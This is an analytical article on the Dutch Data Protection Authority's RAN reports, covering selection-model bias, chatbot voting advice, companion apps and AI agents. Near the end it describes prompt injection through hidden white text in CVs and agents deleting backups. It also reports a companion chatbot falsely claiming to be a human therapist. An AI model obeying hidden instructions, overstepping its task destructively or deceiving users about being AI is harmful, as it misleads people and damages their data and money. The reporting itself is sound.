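# The Dutch Data Protection Authority's AI and Algorithmic Risks Report

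## What is the report, and how does it reach its judgments?

The AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands is a periodic publication of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The report describes how companies and public bodies in the Netherlands use algorithms and AI, how that use affects people and society, and how well the country controls the risks. The first edition came out in July 2023 and the sixth in March 2026. It is usually abbreviated as RAN, after the Dutch title, though some English texts use ARR.

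### The authority and its task

The AP is primarily a privacy supervisor. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on the use of personal data, and can fine organisations that break it. In early 2023 it also began coordinating algorithm supervision. The AP describes this role as coordinating risk signalling, advice and collaboration in its press release on the second edition, *AI and algorithm risks on the rise amidst increased use*. An AP department, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), does this work and writes the RAN.

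The background to the report is the childcare benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. One of its tools was a risk model in which lacking Dutch nationality counted against an applicant. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The next coalition promised a supervisor for algorithms in its agreement of December 2021, and the government then gave that role to the AP. The AP still keeps the tax authority under intensified supervision because of the scandal, according to the report's sixth edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The AP's total budget will fall by 3.1 million euros in 2027, to 56.8 million, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*.

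The RAN signals risks, which is different from enforcing the law. In the first edition, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), the DCA said it aimed to make organisations, politicians and the public aware of risks early enough for them to act. It needs a plausible account of what could go wrong to do that, whereas an investigation needs a law to test a system against. In 2023 the AP named the GDPR and the Dutch Police Data Act as its framework for any such investigation.

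The AP did both kinds of work in the autumn of 2026. In October it signalled possible risks, reporting on a sample it had taken among debt collection agencies. The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to look for debtors' bank details or social media activity, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). The AP warned of wrong decisions and discrimination, and said that a human employee who can answer for the outcome must take part in important decisions. In November it applied rules to one named organisation, publishing the result of a check on the tax authority, which it had already fined several times in recent years. The tax authority fell short on ten of twelve points, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Among other things, it could not demonstrate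 meaningful human involvement where algorithms play a part in decisions.

The RAN also covers matters over which the AP has no power. RAN 6 gives a full page to a court case that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought against Meta. The judge found that Facebook and Instagram users must be able to easily and permanently choose a timeline without profiling. The AP supervises part of the European law in question, but Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish regulator and the European Commission are responsible for enforcing it against Meta.

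A passage about a system in the RAN is not a finding that somebody broke the law, so an adviser who finds a client's system there still has to check whether anyone investigated it. Waag's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens — Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*, an entry in a list of resources for advisers, recommends the reports and correctly notes that the AP can investigate and sanction algorithmic systems.

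### The editions and their title

In July 2023 the DCA planned to publish the report every six months. It treated the first edition as a trial for developing its method, and announced that the first "full" report would follow at the end of that year. It has kept roughly to that schedule since.

| Edition | Date | Special theme |
|---|---|---|
| RAN 1 | July 2023 | No single theme; a first survey with cases such as police and bank algorithms |
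| RAN 2 | Autumn 2023 (English edition winter 2023/24) | Generative AI, incident monitoring, a national AI strategy |
| RAN 3 | Summer 2024 | Information in a democracy, democratic control of AI, profiling and random sampling |
| RAN 4 | February 2025 | Chatbot apps for friendship and mental health |
| RAN 5 | July 2025 | Emotion recognition |
| RAN 6 | February 2026 | Systemic risks, AI in recruitment and selection |

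The date on the cover can be earlier than the publication date. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, an entry in a database of regulatory events, dates the sixth edition's release to 5 March 2026. No seventh edition had been found by 5 December 2026, nine months later, well over the interval the DCA had planned.

The AP has also published about AI outside the series. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, it released an unnumbered "RAN-special" on chatbots and voting advice. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AP urged certain organisations to prepare for a test that, from December 2027, they must carry out before using high-risk AI systems.

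The report's title has changed twice. The first edition was called *Rapportage Algoritmerisico's Nederland*, which explains the abbreviation RAN. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) added "AI" in the second edition, the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), and had dropped "risks" by the sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*. The AP does not comment on this change in the sixth edition's short box explaining the RAN, but its description of the report there has also broadened beyond risks, to a picture of current "opportunities and risks". A year earlier, in *In het kort* (2025), a summary of the fourth edition, the AP still wrote that the RAN describes risks, and trends and developments in them.

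The emphasis has changed less than the new title suggests. Most of the sixth edition's eleven key messages are still warnings, and the first edition already had a paragraph on AI's benefits in healthcare and for people with disabilities.

### What counts as an algorithm

The report's scope stayed the same when "AI" was added to its title. In RAN 1, the DCA stated that it would not distinguish between algorithms and AI in its risk analysis, and it used "algorithms" for everything from a single fixed rule to a neural network. Whether a system belongs in the RAN depends on its effect on people. The DCA usually leaves out algorithms that serve mainly as a safety or control component in a product, because it expects them to have no impact on fundamental rights. Software that steadies a car's brakes is presumably an example.

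There is good reason to cover simple algorithms as well as advanced AI. The DCA pointed out in the same edition that simple systems can do considerable damage, and that many organisations had been using risky but simple algorithms for years without being open about them.

Using the terms "AI" and "algorithm" loosely suits the DCA's own purpose, but an organisation cannot rely on that usage to determine its legal position. The AI Act, the European Union's regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk ones, applies to AI systems and not to every algorithm. When the AP presented the sixth edition in March 2026, it warned that organisations often label AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). An organisation that makes this mistake may overlook its duties under the Act.

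### What goes into an edition

The first edition had three parts, covering recent developments, a closer look at several areas through cases, and policy. Later editions roughly follow this structure. The third, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), opens with key messages and a chapter on overarching developments, continues with three thematic chapters, and ends with policy and regulation. The sixth instead covers policy in the chapter on overarching developments, which is followed by two thematic chapters.

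The key messages are the part most people will read. Some are findings and others are demands, such as the call in RAN 6 for the new cabinet to invest in the capacity of supervisors. One sets out what the AP itself intends to do about AI in recruitment during 2026. It helps to check which kind of message one is quoting.

The overarching chapter relies largely on other people's work. In the sixth edition, it has more than eighty notes before the midpoint of its discussion of government policy. The AP draws on news reports, a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 organisations, scenarios by the Clingendael institute (a Dutch think tank for international relations) and public leaderboards that score language models. The quality of this evidence varies. For instance, the report says in one sentence that a much-discussed MIT study found that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots in companies fail, but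 it does not say how many companies took part or what counted as failure. The leaderboard figures date from December 2025, so they were recent when the report was published in March but are now an outdated measure of what AI systems can do.

In the thematic chapters, the AP adds its own evidence, including tests of chatbots. For the third edition, it studied how municipalities keep democratic control over algorithms. Most of the advice in a later position paper by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) is based on that research. The AP considers many of the conclusions valid for regional and national government as well, although it had not studied those bodies.

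The report also draws on other supervisors and the organisations themselves. In 2023 the DCA announced that the first full edition would use signals from other regulators about potential risks. It can expect fewer such signals where no sector regulator oversees an organisation as a whole, which is also where it expected the greatest difficulties. In the key messages of RAN 6, the AP reports that organisations see poor data quality as the greatest obstacle to reliable AI results, but it does not state there how many organisations told it this.

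The AP lacks a list of the systems in use. The Netherlands has an algorithm register, a public database in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use, but registration is largely voluntary and the register covers only some of them. The DCA wrote in the first edition that without an overview of all algorithms, nobody can determine which of them give most cause for concern, and even a supervisor that looks across every sector has difficulty observing the overall state of risk management.

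Cases therefore reach the RAN partly by chance. In June 2023 the education minister stopped a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the agency that pays student grants, after journalists looked into possible discrimination. The DCA took this as a sign that internal checks in government were not yet reliable. That seems a fair reading of one case, but the DCA had no way of knowing how many similar algorithms no journalist had looked into.

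### The control picture

Since at least the fourth edition, the AP has summarised its view in a table called the control picture (*beheersingsbeeld*). In it, the AP rates nine subjects, or pillars, that together represent how responsibly the Netherlands deals with algorithms and AI. The four possible ratings are on course (green), needs attention (light pink), needs heightened attention (purple) and insufficient progress (dark purple). The ratings from three successive editions are as follows.

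| Pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development and volatility of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and manageability of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Development of a national AI ecosystem | Needs attention | Needs attention | On course |
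| Trust in, attention to and knowledge of algorithms and AI in society | On course | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised, workable standards for AI systems | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
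| Insight into incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and auditing within institutions | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

Five of the nine pillars kept the same rating throughout. The number rated "insufficient progress" rose from two to four in a year, which is the main reason the winter assessment looks worse.

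Frameworks and powers for supervision fell from the best rating to the worst. In February 2025, when the AI Act had been in force for half a year and its first bans had just begun to apply, the AP rated this pillar as on course. By the summer it rated the pillar as needing attention, and in the winter as making insufficient progress, skipping the rating in between. RAN 6 explains that the frameworks and powers are slow to arrive and that changes to the legislation bring uncertainty. Both reasons match public events. The Netherlands, like many member states, had missed the deadlines for organising supervision of the AI Act by a wide margin, and on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. These events make the decline hard to dispute, although the AP could have chosen a milder rating.

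The ratings for the pillar on standards, the technical norms that should tell makers of AI systems how to meet the Act's requirements, are harder to follow. The AP judged progress insufficient in February 2025, raised the pillar to heightened attention in the summer and moved it back to insufficient in the winter. The winter rating has a factual basis, since only one of about ten expected standards, the one on quality management, was far enough along for a consultation in the autumn of 2026. But in the sixth edition's table the AP gives reasons only for the latest rating, so it is unclear what had improved by the summer. Drafting may have picked up for a while, or little may have changed and the AP was briefly more hopeful.

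The AP explains the colours in a note under the table, but it gives no threshold for any pillar, such as a number of published standards or a share of government algorithms in the register. The ratings are expert judgments with a sentence or two of explanation, rather than measurements. Readers can use them to see what worries the AP and whether those worries have grown, but a two-step change on one pillar may not be as large as a two-step change on another.

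Comparison over time is also difficult because, as the AP points out in the note, a broad change in society demands a higher level of control every year. A pillar can therefore stay at the same level, or even drop, while things improve. This seems to have happened with registration. The AP acknowledges that more algorithms were in the register by the winter of 2025/26, yet the pillar stood a step lower than in February 2025.

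The labels also don't quite form a single scale. The AP uses "on course" and "insufficient progress" to rate progress, but "needs attention" to indicate urgency. This is how the pillar on trust, attention and knowledge can be green in all three editions even though the AP calls public trust fragile in the explanation beside the rating. The AP rates the pillar as a whole, and it sees encouraging signs in the attention people pay to algorithms and in the control of risks.

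The only pillar that rose over the year was the national AI ecosystem, which covers investment and new initiatives, including a Dutch AI factory. Progress there does not protect anyone by itself. In the same edition, the AP complains that AI is being adopted too quickly for control to develop alongside it.

The AP also has a stake in its rating of supervision, since it wants supervisors to have clear powers and more capacity. This is no reason to dismiss the rating, because the missed deadlines are a matter of record.

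Insight into incidents has the worst rating in all three editions. The AP says this is because incidents often stay hidden, organisations learn too little from those that come out, and preparation for future reporting duties is inadequate. This also weakens the other ratings in the table, because the AP has to rate areas such as risk management and the understanding of new risks with an incomplete record of what has gone wrong.

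## Which risks does the report keep returning to, and on what evidence?

The RAN keeps returning to four risks: that selection models discriminate, that AI is used to judge people on doubtful grounds, that it distorts the information voters get, and that chatbots harm people who turn to them for company or help. The AP has the most detailed evidence on the first risk and the weakest on the second.

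### Discrimination by selection models

A selection model picks people or files for closer checking. Insurers use such models to look for false claims, banks to look for suspicious payments, and government bodies to look for errors in tax returns or benefits. Almost everyone is screened this way without noticing, because nothing happens unless the model flags them.

In 2023 the AP's concern rested largely on the childcare benefits scandal and, that summer, the scandal over DUO's fraud detection algorithm. An investigation later concluded that DUO had discriminated, and the government apologised. By the summer of 2024, in the third edition of the report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), the AP was also advising organisations, as a remedy, to consider checking a random sample of cases alongside the ones their model picks.

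Developers train fraud risk models on past fraud cases, which come from past checks. If inspectors checked one group more closely, they found more fraud there, and the model will give that group a higher risk score. Inspectors then check the group even more often, and the fraud they find becomes training data for the next version of the model. Leaving out a sensitive characteristic such as migration background doesn't solve this, because a postcode or a holiday destination can stand in for it.

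Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and 2 per cent are fraudulent in both group A and group B. The insurer doesn't know this. Its model flags 500 claims, which inspectors then check.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 180 |
| Claims the model flags | 400 | 100 |
| Fraud that inspectors find | 16 | 4 |
| Fraud that they miss | 4 | 176 |

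Group A accounts for a tenth of all fraud, but an honest claimant in that group has a 39 per cent chance of an inspection, against 1 per cent in group B. The insurer sees only the flagged claims and the fraud among them. The model looks fair because 4 per cent of the flagged claims in each group are fraudulent, and the focus on group A looks justified because that group accounts for 80 per cent of the fraud found.

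If the inspectors also check 1,000 random claims, they will find on average 2 frauds in group A and 18 in group B, which exposes the skew. They will also learn that flagged claims are only twice as likely to be fraudulent as random ones. In a similar example in RAN 3, people of one nationality make 95 per cent of the claims an insurer's model selects but account for only 15 per cent of the fraud in a random sample.

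Random cases also keep inspectors alert. People tend to take a computer's output as true, a habit known as automation bias. If inspectors don't know whether a file was selected by the model or at random, they have to judge it on its contents.

Random checks bother people who have given no cause for suspicion, 980 of them in the example above. A smaller sample would bother fewer people but soon becomes useless, because 100 random claims would contain about two frauds, too few to compare groups. The AP doesn't specify a sample size because it depends on the model. It also notes that random selection doesn't in itself justify a step as intrusive as searching someone's house.

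Nobody can detect discrimination against an ethnic group in a sample without knowing who belongs to that group, and the GDPR generally prohibits processing such information. In 2024 the AP could only point to a possible exception in the AI Act, under strict conditions. Two years later it told the finance ministry that the tax authority may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data to check for discrimination, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026).

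### The tax authority's hundred models

The insurers in RAN 3 are fictitious, but in 2025 the AP asked a real organisation, the tax authority, about all the selection models it was using. There were more than a hundred, according to the AP's analysis of the answers, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025). The oldest dated from the mid-1990s, and for more than 15 per cent the tax authority didn't know when it had started using them. Machine learning had helped set the criteria or their weights in only a small number, which supports the AP's decision to cover simple algorithms in the RAN.

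The selection criteria came from general experience for 40 per cent of the models and from statistical analysis for fewer than 10 per cent. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. The AP doesn't accept experience as a justification. It says a public body must be able to show in advance why a criterion is objectively justified, for example because it follows from the law or a validated analysis supports it.

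The tax authority reported human involvement for more than three quarters of the models and none for almost 15 per cent; for the rest it didn't know. These answers alone don't show whether it complied with Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The AP counts human involvement as meaningful only if the employee has the relevant information, broadly understands how the model reached its selection and can go against it. A lack of human involvement isn't automatically a violation, since some decisions don't have legal or similarly significant effects.

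The tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's standard study of the risks of processing personal data, on the processes around fewer than 10 per cent of the models. For more than 80 per cent, it had not done one and had no known plan to. It had tested very few models for bias and had not carried out the government's human rights assessment for any model.

All these figures come from the tax authority, and its departments seem to have read some questions differently. For example, the judgment of a team of experts counted as "general experience" in one place and as a "scientific or legal" basis in another. The tax authority also said afterwards that it had more documentation, some of it unfinished or not yet in use, which the AP couldn't take into account. The split between kinds of justification is therefore rough, but the shortage of impact assessments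 is much too large to be explained by different readings of the questions.

None of this proves that the hundred models discriminate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that it couldn't establish, with the information available, whether the tax authority complied with Article 22. According to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2025), the junior minister responsible for tax, it did find discriminatory processing, including by nationality, in the Risk Analysis Model, an older database of tax data on citizens and businesses.

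The AP also refers to a court case in which the tax authority's system had singled out a person's tax return. It did so partly because an earlier year's return had needed correction and partly because the deduction for care costs was high for the person's income. The AP warns that rules like these could single out chronically ill or disabled people on low incomes year after year.

The AP applied an idea from the RAN in its supervision a year later, when it cited the report in advising the tax authority to take a random sample. It also asked for evidence that risk selection uncovers more violations than random checks alone would, which is hard to provide without doing some random checks.

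In its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) expressed "serious concerns" and asked for a plan by 1 December. It received the plan on time and, in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), called it a solid basis but warned that delay could lead to heavier enforcement. The tax authority intended to finish testing the models with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and then repair any defects.

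The AP's critical verdict of November 2026 therefore came too early to show whether the plan works. The verdict covers the period from 2024 to mid-2026, according to 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). Among other criticisms, the AP said the tax authority still did too little to prevent discrimination by automated selection criteria. A tax authority spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere, Dagblad010 reported.

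### Judging people: emotions and job applications

In 2024 the AP noted the use of cameras to monitor behaviour in supermarkets, gyms and public transport. Its next two themes in this area concern systems that go further and infer from a person's behaviour what the person feels or is capable of.

Emotion recognition software infers feelings from signals such as a person's face, voice or heart rate. The AP made it the special theme of RAN 5 in July 2025 and reported that its use was growing across sectors while its effectiveness remained contested, according to Digital Policy Alert. The inference is the weak point, because a loud voice may mean anger, enthusiasm or a bad phone line, and people differ in how they show what they feel. Even a system that measures the voice perfectly can misjudge the feeling, so better sensors won't necessarily help. The AI Act bans the technique in workplaces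 and education, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally treats other uses as high-risk.

Job applicants face a similar problem. RAN 6 describes AI at many stages of hiring, from writing the vacancy text to video interviews conducted by virtual recruiters. Applicants also use it to polish their letters and CVs. This probably makes a good letter less informative to employers and may give them another reason to rely on tests.

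The AP sees employers using game-based assessments, which score candidates on how they play short games, for a first round of filtering. It says outsiders can't tell how the results of some online assessments predict whether someone suits a particular vacancy. Candidates may also struggle to get an explanation of their result or to contest it.

The AP also describes an online assessment that compares candidates and shows the employer different, more detailed information than the candidate gets. The AP considers this hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation. A candidate who has seen only a general summary can't point out a mistake in the detailed scores behind a rejection.

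The AP sets three demands for providers of recruitment systems. They must make sure the system helps to select the most suitable candidate, and know how it does so. They must make sure it doesn't discriminate. And they must be able to explain to the candidate how the system reached its estimate, advice or choice. Meeting one demand doesn't guarantee meeting the others. For example, a model trained on a company's past hires might predict very accurately whom its managers would choose, and so reproduce their prejudices.

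The AP also wants the procedure as a whole to meet these standards. Small differences in each round can compound. In a procedure with four rounds, candidates from one group might pass each round 90 per cent as often as everyone else. A supplier looking only at its own round might see little cause for alarm, but the group's chance of passing all four would be only 66 per cent of everyone else's.

The key messages of RAN 6 don't cover how common any of these practices are. The AP acknowledges that the public has only limited information about which systems are available and who uses them. Its examples show that the problems exist, but estimating their scale would require data the AP was still trying to collect. Its plans for 2026 included assessing whether job platforms meet the transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services.

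### Information and democracy

Generative AI was already a theme of the second edition, in 2023. A year later, the AP gave a whole chapter of RAN 3 to its effect on information in a democracy. The chapter mainly explained how harm could arise. Generative AI lets malicious people produce disinformation on a large scale, and it makes errors and repeats stereotypes without anyone intending it. People can't sort through so much material themselves, so they depend on large technology companies to filter it, and the number of Dutch-speaking moderators at those companies was falling. The AP admitted that the actual effect on democracy was difficult to measure.

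For the parliamentary election of October 2025, the AP tested how four chatbots respond when someone asks them how to vote. It built voter profiles from the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two Dutch voting aids that compare a user's opinions with the parties' positions, and asked each chatbot for the top three parties for each profile. Because the parties' positions on the statements were known, the AP could check whether the advice fitted the profile.

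The chatbots often failed to put the party that best matched a profile first. In more than 56 per cent of cases they put one of the same two parties first, the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA or the radical right PVV. One chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent of cases. Profiles on the left tended to get GroenLinks-PvdA and profiles on the right the PVV. Some other parties, such as the Christian democratic CDA, hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions.

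It isn't clear why the models' advice leaned towards the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. The two parties had won the most seats in the 2023 election, so they may have appeared more often in the models' training text. The lean would then reflect how well known the parties were rather than a political preference, but voters could still get the wrong advice.

The profiles were artificial, which limits the test. A real voter might mention only two or three issues, or ask follow-up questions, and get different advice. Voting aids are also an imperfect benchmark, because the choice of statements affects which party ranks first. These objections weaken the exact percentages more than the general result, because a chatbot given a party's own positions should be able to name that party reasonably often.

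The test can't show how many people asked a chatbot for advice, let alone followed it, though RAN 6 cites figures showing that 11 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent of the Dutch population. The results also apply only to chatbots as they were in the autumn of 2025, and developers have replaced many models since.

RAN 6 describes the test alongside other events in the campaign. People shared AI-generated images and songs about politicians and the arrival of asylum centres, regularly without mentioning that AI had made them. The AP was pleased that this led to public debate. These examples don't show how many voters were misled. Between 2024 and 2026, the AP's evidence about what chatbots tell voters improved considerably, but its evidence about how this affects elections improved much less.

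### Companion apps and the protection of children

For RAN 4, published in February 2025, the AP tested nine chatbot apps for friendship and mental health. This was before it tested chatbots as voting aids. Some of the nine were companion apps, which imitate a relationship of trust, and others were marketed as improving users' mental health. The AP looked at whether the apps were transparent and consistent, how they responded to mental health problems, and what they did in a crisis. In the crisis tests, it varied how explicitly the user revealed the crisis, from an indirect remark or action to a direct statement, and recorded whether the chatbot referred the user to sources of help.

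The chatbots hardly ever referred users in crisis to professional help, according to the summary by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). They were also not open enough about being AI. In an October 2024 conversation, a companion app playing a therapist assured the tester that it was a "100% real live person". The AP judged that this generation of apps was generally not transparent or reliable enough, and was risky in a crisis.

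Nine apps are a small sample of a fast-changing market, and the test measured the apps' responses rather than harm to users. The test is still useful evidence, because an app that poses as a therapist and fails to mention a helpline has a serious defect, however many people encounter it. The same edition cites market research showing that people worldwide installed AI chatbots 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024, but that figure covers AI chatbots in general, so it is weaker evidence of the size of the problem.

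A year later the AP was more worried, mostly because of evidence gathered by others. RAN 6 says that the use of chatbots for friendship and mental health support seems to have increased. It cites the American parents who sued OpenAI after their teenage son's suicide, a growing number of reported cases of psychosis linked to chatbots, and studies that found harmful advice and manipulative tactics. The AP expects the true number of incidents to be higher, because some remain out of sight. That is plausible, but it is an inference. A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death, and reports may have increased partly because journalists are paying more attention.

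The sixth edition also puts more emphasis on children. One of its key messages is that children and young people still have too little protection against the risks of AI systems. They use chatbots for homework and increasingly for emotional advice and company. The AP is most concerned about the vulnerable among them, who use these apps relatively often and are less able to judge the risks. It adds that the apps may be addictive.

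The figures on young people are less specific than that message. RAN 6 cites a study which found that users under 26 send almost half of all messages to ChatGPT, but that age group includes many adults, and the figure is not about the Netherlands. It supports the claim that young people use chatbots a lot, but does not show how many Dutch children confide in one.

Providers have responded to the criticism. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT after complaints about its use for therapy, Anthropic enabled its chatbot Claude to end some conversations, and Meta announced measures to make conversations with children less risky. The AP doubts whether such changes are effective enough or solve the underlying problems. It could fairly easily repeat its crisis test on the newer versions to check at least whether referrals to help have improved.

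## What did the report expect of the future, and has it held up?

Most of what the AP expected has happened, partly because its predictions were rarely specific enough to be proved wrong. It correctly expected AI to spread faster than organisations could control it, and it recognised early that AI agents, systems that carry out actions themselves, would make control harder. RAN 6's remark that applications of agents were often still experimental was out of date within months.

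### Warnings rather than forecasts

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) wrote in the first edition that the report "does not contain any predictions", and repeated this in the second and third, but all three editions look ahead. In the second edition (RAN 2), the AP expected the use of new applications to "take further flight" in the coming months and years. In RAN 6, it explicitly writes that it "expects" certain developments, and the short box explaining the report no longer includes the disclaimer.

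The AP gives no probabilities for the expectations discussed below, and it gives dates for only a few. This makes it hard to call the AP overconfident or to give it much credit. For example, it was safe to predict in 2023 that the use of AI would grow.

The most clearly dated plan of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) was for a sandbox, a scheme in which supervisors help makers of AI systems apply the AI Act. In RAN 5, in July 2025, the AP wrote that "the definitive sandbox starts at the latest in August 2026", according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. That date had lost its basis by RAN 6, seven months later. The AP now wrote that the sandbox could not start without an implementing law and adequate funding, and it expected a decision on the funding only in the second quarter of 2026.

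RAN 6 refers readers to the Clingendael institute's three scenarios for how AI could develop and what each would mean for national security. All three involve risks to democracy, critical sectors and the supply of information. Clingendael also sees opportunities in sectors where the Netherlands is strong. The AP concludes that a long-term view is necessary, but doesn't say which scenario it finds most likely. It may not need to, since a country can prepare for risks common to all three without knowing which scenario will come true.

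The AP has also worked on its own scenarios outside the series. *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), its vision on generative AI, has a chapter on the year 2030. An AP inspector also led a workshop on four scenarios that differed in whether people use responsible solutions and whether European law is effective. Participants considered one of the four desirable but difficult for the AP to influence, according to *Break-out sessie* (2025), the notes from ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society.

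### Use has outrun control

In July 2023 the AP warned that risky algorithms could become embedded in Dutch society without sufficient control. Half a year later it wrote that risk management was improving but couldn't keep up with innovation. In RAN 3 it argued for acting early, with the analogy that it is easier to require airbags before everyone has bought a car without one. But people know least about a technology's harms when it is new, and the AP wrote in the same report that nobody fully understood the long-term effects of AI. Its argument therefore supports caution more than detailed rules, and the AP did advise caution to organisations that doubted their own risk management.

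In RAN 1, the AP wrote that government algorithms and their risks had to be identified by the first half of 2024. The algorithm register is a rough measure of whether this happened. When the ministries later took stock for the AI Act, they found 370 algorithms. According to RAN 6, the register contained 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 in November, so at least 138 of the 370 were still missing.

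The quality of the entries is also uneven. Almost 20 per cent of the algorithms that public bodies registered or updated between June and December 2025 were tools for sending secure email or anonymising documents. Only 15 per cent concerned municipalities' core tasks in social services and care.

Registration measures openness rather than control, and an organisation may manage an unregistered algorithm well. Still, a government that doesn't know or disclose what it uses is unlikely to be in full control of it. The AP's 2023 warning that control would fall behind was right about the direction, but the AP never said how far, so we can't check whether it judged the size of the problem correctly.

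In RAN 3 the AP wrote that AI incidents could occur "more and more frequently", which is too general to check. In RAN 2 it had cited an OECD monitor that showed a tenfold rise in incidents within a year. But the OECD counts incidents that appear in the news, and the AP acknowledged that generative AI had attracted a lot of attention. By RAN 6 the number of such reports was still rising, while their share of all news about AI had fallen slightly. The rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous or only that people are using it more.

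An appendix to RAN 3 explains why AI risks are so hard to control, and the explanation has held up. The AP starts with what it calls, in a way, the simplest situation, in which one organisation builds a simple system and uses it itself. The organisation has to decide what the system is for and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It then has to choose a measure of fairness, test the system, keep logs during use and have the results audited. Each step depends on earlier ones. An auditor can't check fairness if nobody chose a measure for it, and can't trace the cause of an incident without logs.

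The work becomes more complex when several organisations and models are involved. RAN 6 lists unclear ownership in AI supply chains and limited opportunities for auditing among the main obstacles. The tax authority's hundred selection models, most of them fairly simple, suggest that many organisations haven't yet mastered this work even for simple models.

### AI agents

In February 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in its summary of RAN 4 that applications such as AI agents add complexity, which makes control both more important and harder. This is the best piece of foresight in the series, though it takes up only two sentences of the summary.

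An agent receives a goal in ordinary language, divides it into steps and carries them out, for instance by operating a mouse and keyboard virtually. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) notes in its vision that an agent can run in the background all day, almost invisibly. Control becomes more important because mistakes have direct consequences. The AP's examples in RAN 6 range from ordering the wrong product to deleting data or paying the wrong person. It is also harder to keep control, because users don't specify the steps in advance and have to give the agent access even for small errands, such as letting it see their calendar to book a haircut.

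Another weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The AP writes that robust solutions are lacking. RAN 6 describes the same trick, without using the term, when it discusses job applicants who put invisible white text in their CVs telling screening software to rank them first. In recruitment this produces a bad shortlist, but an agent that reads email and can make payments might send money to a criminal.

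On 12 February 2026 the AP warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. This open-source tool runs on the user's own computer and can access emails, files and online accounts, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns*. The AP responded quickly, but the product was already spreading. Six days earlier, a member of parliament had asked the government about an article that called a fast-growing autonomous assistant a "disaster waiting to happen" (Zwinkels, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*).

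In RAN 6, the AP more specifically expected people to encounter agents without looking for them, because companies build them into browsers and operating systems. It cited an agent in Windows 11 and Google's and OpenAI's work on browsers and payments. These products already existed or were in development, so the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

The report's prediction is probably coming true. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, in November 2026 the British financial regulator published its approach to agents, and its Dutch counterpart, the AFM, reported that one in seven Dutch consumers had used generative AI assistants for financial matters in the past year. That figure may include people who only asked a chatbot about a mortgage and did not have an agent arrange one. Neither publication, as summarised by the site, gives the number of people who have an agent they never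 asked for.

The AP's remark that agent applications were often still experimental was reasonable in the winter of 2025/26. It cited the McKinsey survey, in which most organisations were experimenting with agents but practical use lagged behind expectations. The AP also suspected that some products advertised as agents were ordinary chatbots.

By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AP noted in RAN 6 that people were already using a few applications on a large scale. The word "experimental" may still describe how many Dutch offices use agents, but it no longer describes the technology. RAN 6 is still the latest edition in the series.

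The AP's warnings about agents don't depend on that assessment. RAN 6 warns, for instance, that agents can pursue their goals in unexpected ways. An agent told to free up storage space might delete a company's only backups.

The safeguards the AP recommends include instructing an agent to stick to a single task and restricting what it can access. In a case like this, restricting access is the better safeguard. The agent could have deleted the backups while sticking to its task, but it couldn't have deleted them if it had lacked permission to, however badly it misjudged their importance.

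### Open models

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware. In RAN 6 the AP saw a shift towards such models, as hardware improved, models became more efficient and the gap with closed models narrowed. It expected that organisations would depend less on individual providers and that powerful AI would become easier to use for dangerous purposes.

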